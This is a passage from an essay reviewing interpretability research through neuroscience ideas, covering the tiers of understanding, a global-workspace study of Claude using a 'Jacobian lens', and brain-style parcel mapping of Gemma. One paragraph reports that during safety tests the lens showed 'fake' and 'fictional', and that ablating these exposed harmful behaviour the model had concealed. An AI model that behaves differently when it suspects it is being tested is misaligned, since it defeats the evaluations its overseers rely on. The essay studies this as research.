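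On the Hopfieldian view, which neurons are involved and how they are wired matter only secondarily, as the way a brain realises the representational space. Reaching a decision, for instance, might be movement from a region that stands for uncertainty to one that stands for a choice, and two brains with different wiring could make the same movement.

Neural networks provide some support for this. Rotating an attention head's queries and keys together changes the weights but not how well each query matches each key, so the geometry explains the head's behaviour better than any single weight does. The belief states that Shai and colleagues found are another example, since no list of important heads would have revealed them.

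But a space of activity doesn't show which of its directions the network uses. Sutter and colleagues could find an algorithm's variables even in networks with random weights when they used flexible enough maps. Researchers have to change a pattern and observe the effect to find out whether the network uses it, and they need the connections to explain how it arises. So for neural networks it seems better to use populations to identify what a network represents, and connections to explain how one representation leads to the next. This view is closer to the pluralism of Williams and colleagues than to Barack and Krakauer's ranking.

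### Tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use features and circuits to ask whether language models understand anything. They start from Wittgenstein's remark that one kind of understanding consists in "seeing connections" and distinguish three tiers of understanding. A model has *conceptual* understanding if it connects different appearances of the same thing. It has *state-of-the-world* understanding if it connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes. It has *principled* understanding if it finds a rule that connects many facts.

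They synthesise other people's experiments and report no new measurements. Their main example for the first tier is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature was active for descriptions of the bridge in several languages and for photographs of it. A feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general would also respond to these inputs, but this one was most active only when the Golden Gate Bridge was present. When researchers amplified it, the model brought up the bridge in answer to almost anything, including a question about the most fattening food at McDonald's.

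Beckmann and Queloz cite grokking as evidence for the third tier. During grokking, measures of a network's internal complexity fall just as it starts to generalise. We would have no reason to expect this drop if the network were just a table of word frequencies, so it counts strongly against the view that networks only ever store surface statistics.

A more modest description would also cover all the results without using the word "understanding": networks learn useful distinctions, store facts and sometimes compress many facts into a rule. Beckmann and Queloz's own definition of a feature fits this description, since they define it as a task-relevant dimension along which a model learns to tell inputs apart. The word "understanding" adds an ordering from concepts to facts to principles, and suggests that what happens in the model is analogous to what happens when people understand something.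 The analogy is awkward for a one-layer transformer that adds numbers as on a clock face, which seems to reach the highest tier though it can do nothing else. Beckmann and Queloz could accept this, since they want to replace the question of whether models understand with one about how they work, but most people would mean more than that by "understands addition".

### A global workspace in language models

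A more ambitious comparison draws on *global workspace theory*. The theory holds that the brain has many specialised processors that work separately and outside awareness, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, from which many other processes can read it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for something that plays the same role in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checked key results on other Claude models.

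They began with representations that a model could put into words. For each layer, they calculated how much a small change in the residual stream h would move the final residual stream at that position or any later one, and averaged over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of (∂h_final / ∂h)

Multiplying an activation by J, and then by the matrix that converts final activations into token scores, gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Because J is averaged over prompts, the list reflects what the activation generally disposes the model to say, rather than what the model happens to say on one prompt. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the *Jacobian lens*. They use *J-space* for the activations that can be built from a small number of the lens's word directions, usually no more than 25. J-space accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in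 the model's activations.

In one test, researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer, and when they swapped its direction for that of "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They then split the model's full representations of various concepts into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. Swapping it brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the remainder, with both changes scaled to the same size.

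This contrast is less surprising than it looks. Gurnee and colleagues selected the directions by their average effect on the model's words, so one would expect them to affect its words more than whatever is left over. They acknowledge that some link to verbal report follows from the construction. The more informative results concern properties that they did not build in:

- When they told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in the lens. Telling it to ignore a concept made the concept appear less often, but still more often than if they hadn't mentioned it.
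- The model continued a passage in the past tense whether or not anyone asked about tense, but "past" appeared in the lens only when they asked. The model was evidently using the tense in both cases.
- With the J-space suppressed, the model could still write fluently, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning.

The term "workspace" also implies that one small set of representations serves reporting, deliberate control and reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues therefore predicted that changing what a model would say if asked would change how it reasons when it isn't asked. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in the same situations without an interruption, and ablating the associated words from the J-space largely undid the improvement. The ablation should have had less effect if the training had improved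 behaviour by some other route.

Most of the data fit a simpler description, in which the J-space is a shared store of intermediate results and need not be compared with conscious access. Later layers use the results of earlier ones, so a common format is useful, and in a model trained to produce words that format may well resemble words. Gurnee and colleagues themselves list differences from the brain. A transformer has no clearly separate input processors, broadcasting happens in a single pass through the layers rather than in loops, and it is unclear whether anything corresponds to *ignition*, the sudden onset with which information enters the workspace in the brain. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the work doesn't show whether Claude has experiences.

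Anthropic also invited outside comment. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, describe the finding as "reportable" representations within a band of intermediate layers. They add that Anthropic's report was still changing as they wrote, partly in response to their questions.

The lens mostly shows single words, which limits what it can reveal about beliefs. During some safety tests it showed "fake" and "fictional", and ablating these representations could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had otherwise concealed. This shows that the representations influenced the model's behaviour, but it doesn't establish that the model believed it was being tested. As Chalmers would point out, an active concept isn't yet a proposition, and "fake" could belong to a judgement that the scenario is fake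 or to a question about whether it is. Deciding between these readings would require knowing what else the model had bound to the word and whether the effect varied with the strength of the evidence that the scenario was a test.

### Mapping functions as if in a brain

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, borrow their method from brain mapping, in which neuroscientists divide the cortex into regions by function. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from language models, mainly the small Gemma2-2B, and grouped features that responded to similar tasks into *parcels*. They tried between 10 and 300 parcels and chose 270, which scored best on a mix of criteria. They then labelled the parcels with functions such as "contradiction analysis", linked them to broader capabilities, and arranged the capabilities in four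 layers, from perception through representation and abstraction to application.

The parcels are more than arbitrary groups. Texts that strongly activated the same parcel were more alike than texts that activated different ones (average similarity 0.64 versus 0.43), and descriptions of the parcels helped predict which new examples would activate them. Suppressing the parcels linked to a capability reduced the probability of correct answers more than suppressing unrelated ones did. These results are evidence that the parcels meet Harding's conditions of information and use. Sun and colleagues also report that hallucination, bias, sycophancy and failures to refuse each disturb the parcels in a different way, but a disturbed parcel doesn't necessarily misrepresent anything.

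Giving a parcel a cognitive label implies that it will do the same kind of work in untested tasks. But the parcels may only group features by subject matter and wording. Tasks that test the same ability often use similar language, so features could respond to the same tasks because of the words in them. The layers raise a similar doubt, because Sun and colleagues took them from Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of educational goals, and sorted capabilities by the layers' descriptions. They found that parcels in a layer resembled their own layer's description more than the others', but the sorting itself would partly produce that result.

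There is better evidence that some abilities depend on others. In synthetic tests on Pythia models, adding simple retrieval to training on two-step questions improved two-step reasoning more than adding extra two-step questions did. This supports an order of learning, but it doesn't show that the 270 parcels are the right units or have the right names. To test a name such as "contradiction analysis", one could write contradictory pairs of statements that don't use words like "not" or "never", and consistent pairs that do. If the parcel responded only to the consistent pairs, it would be detecting negative words.
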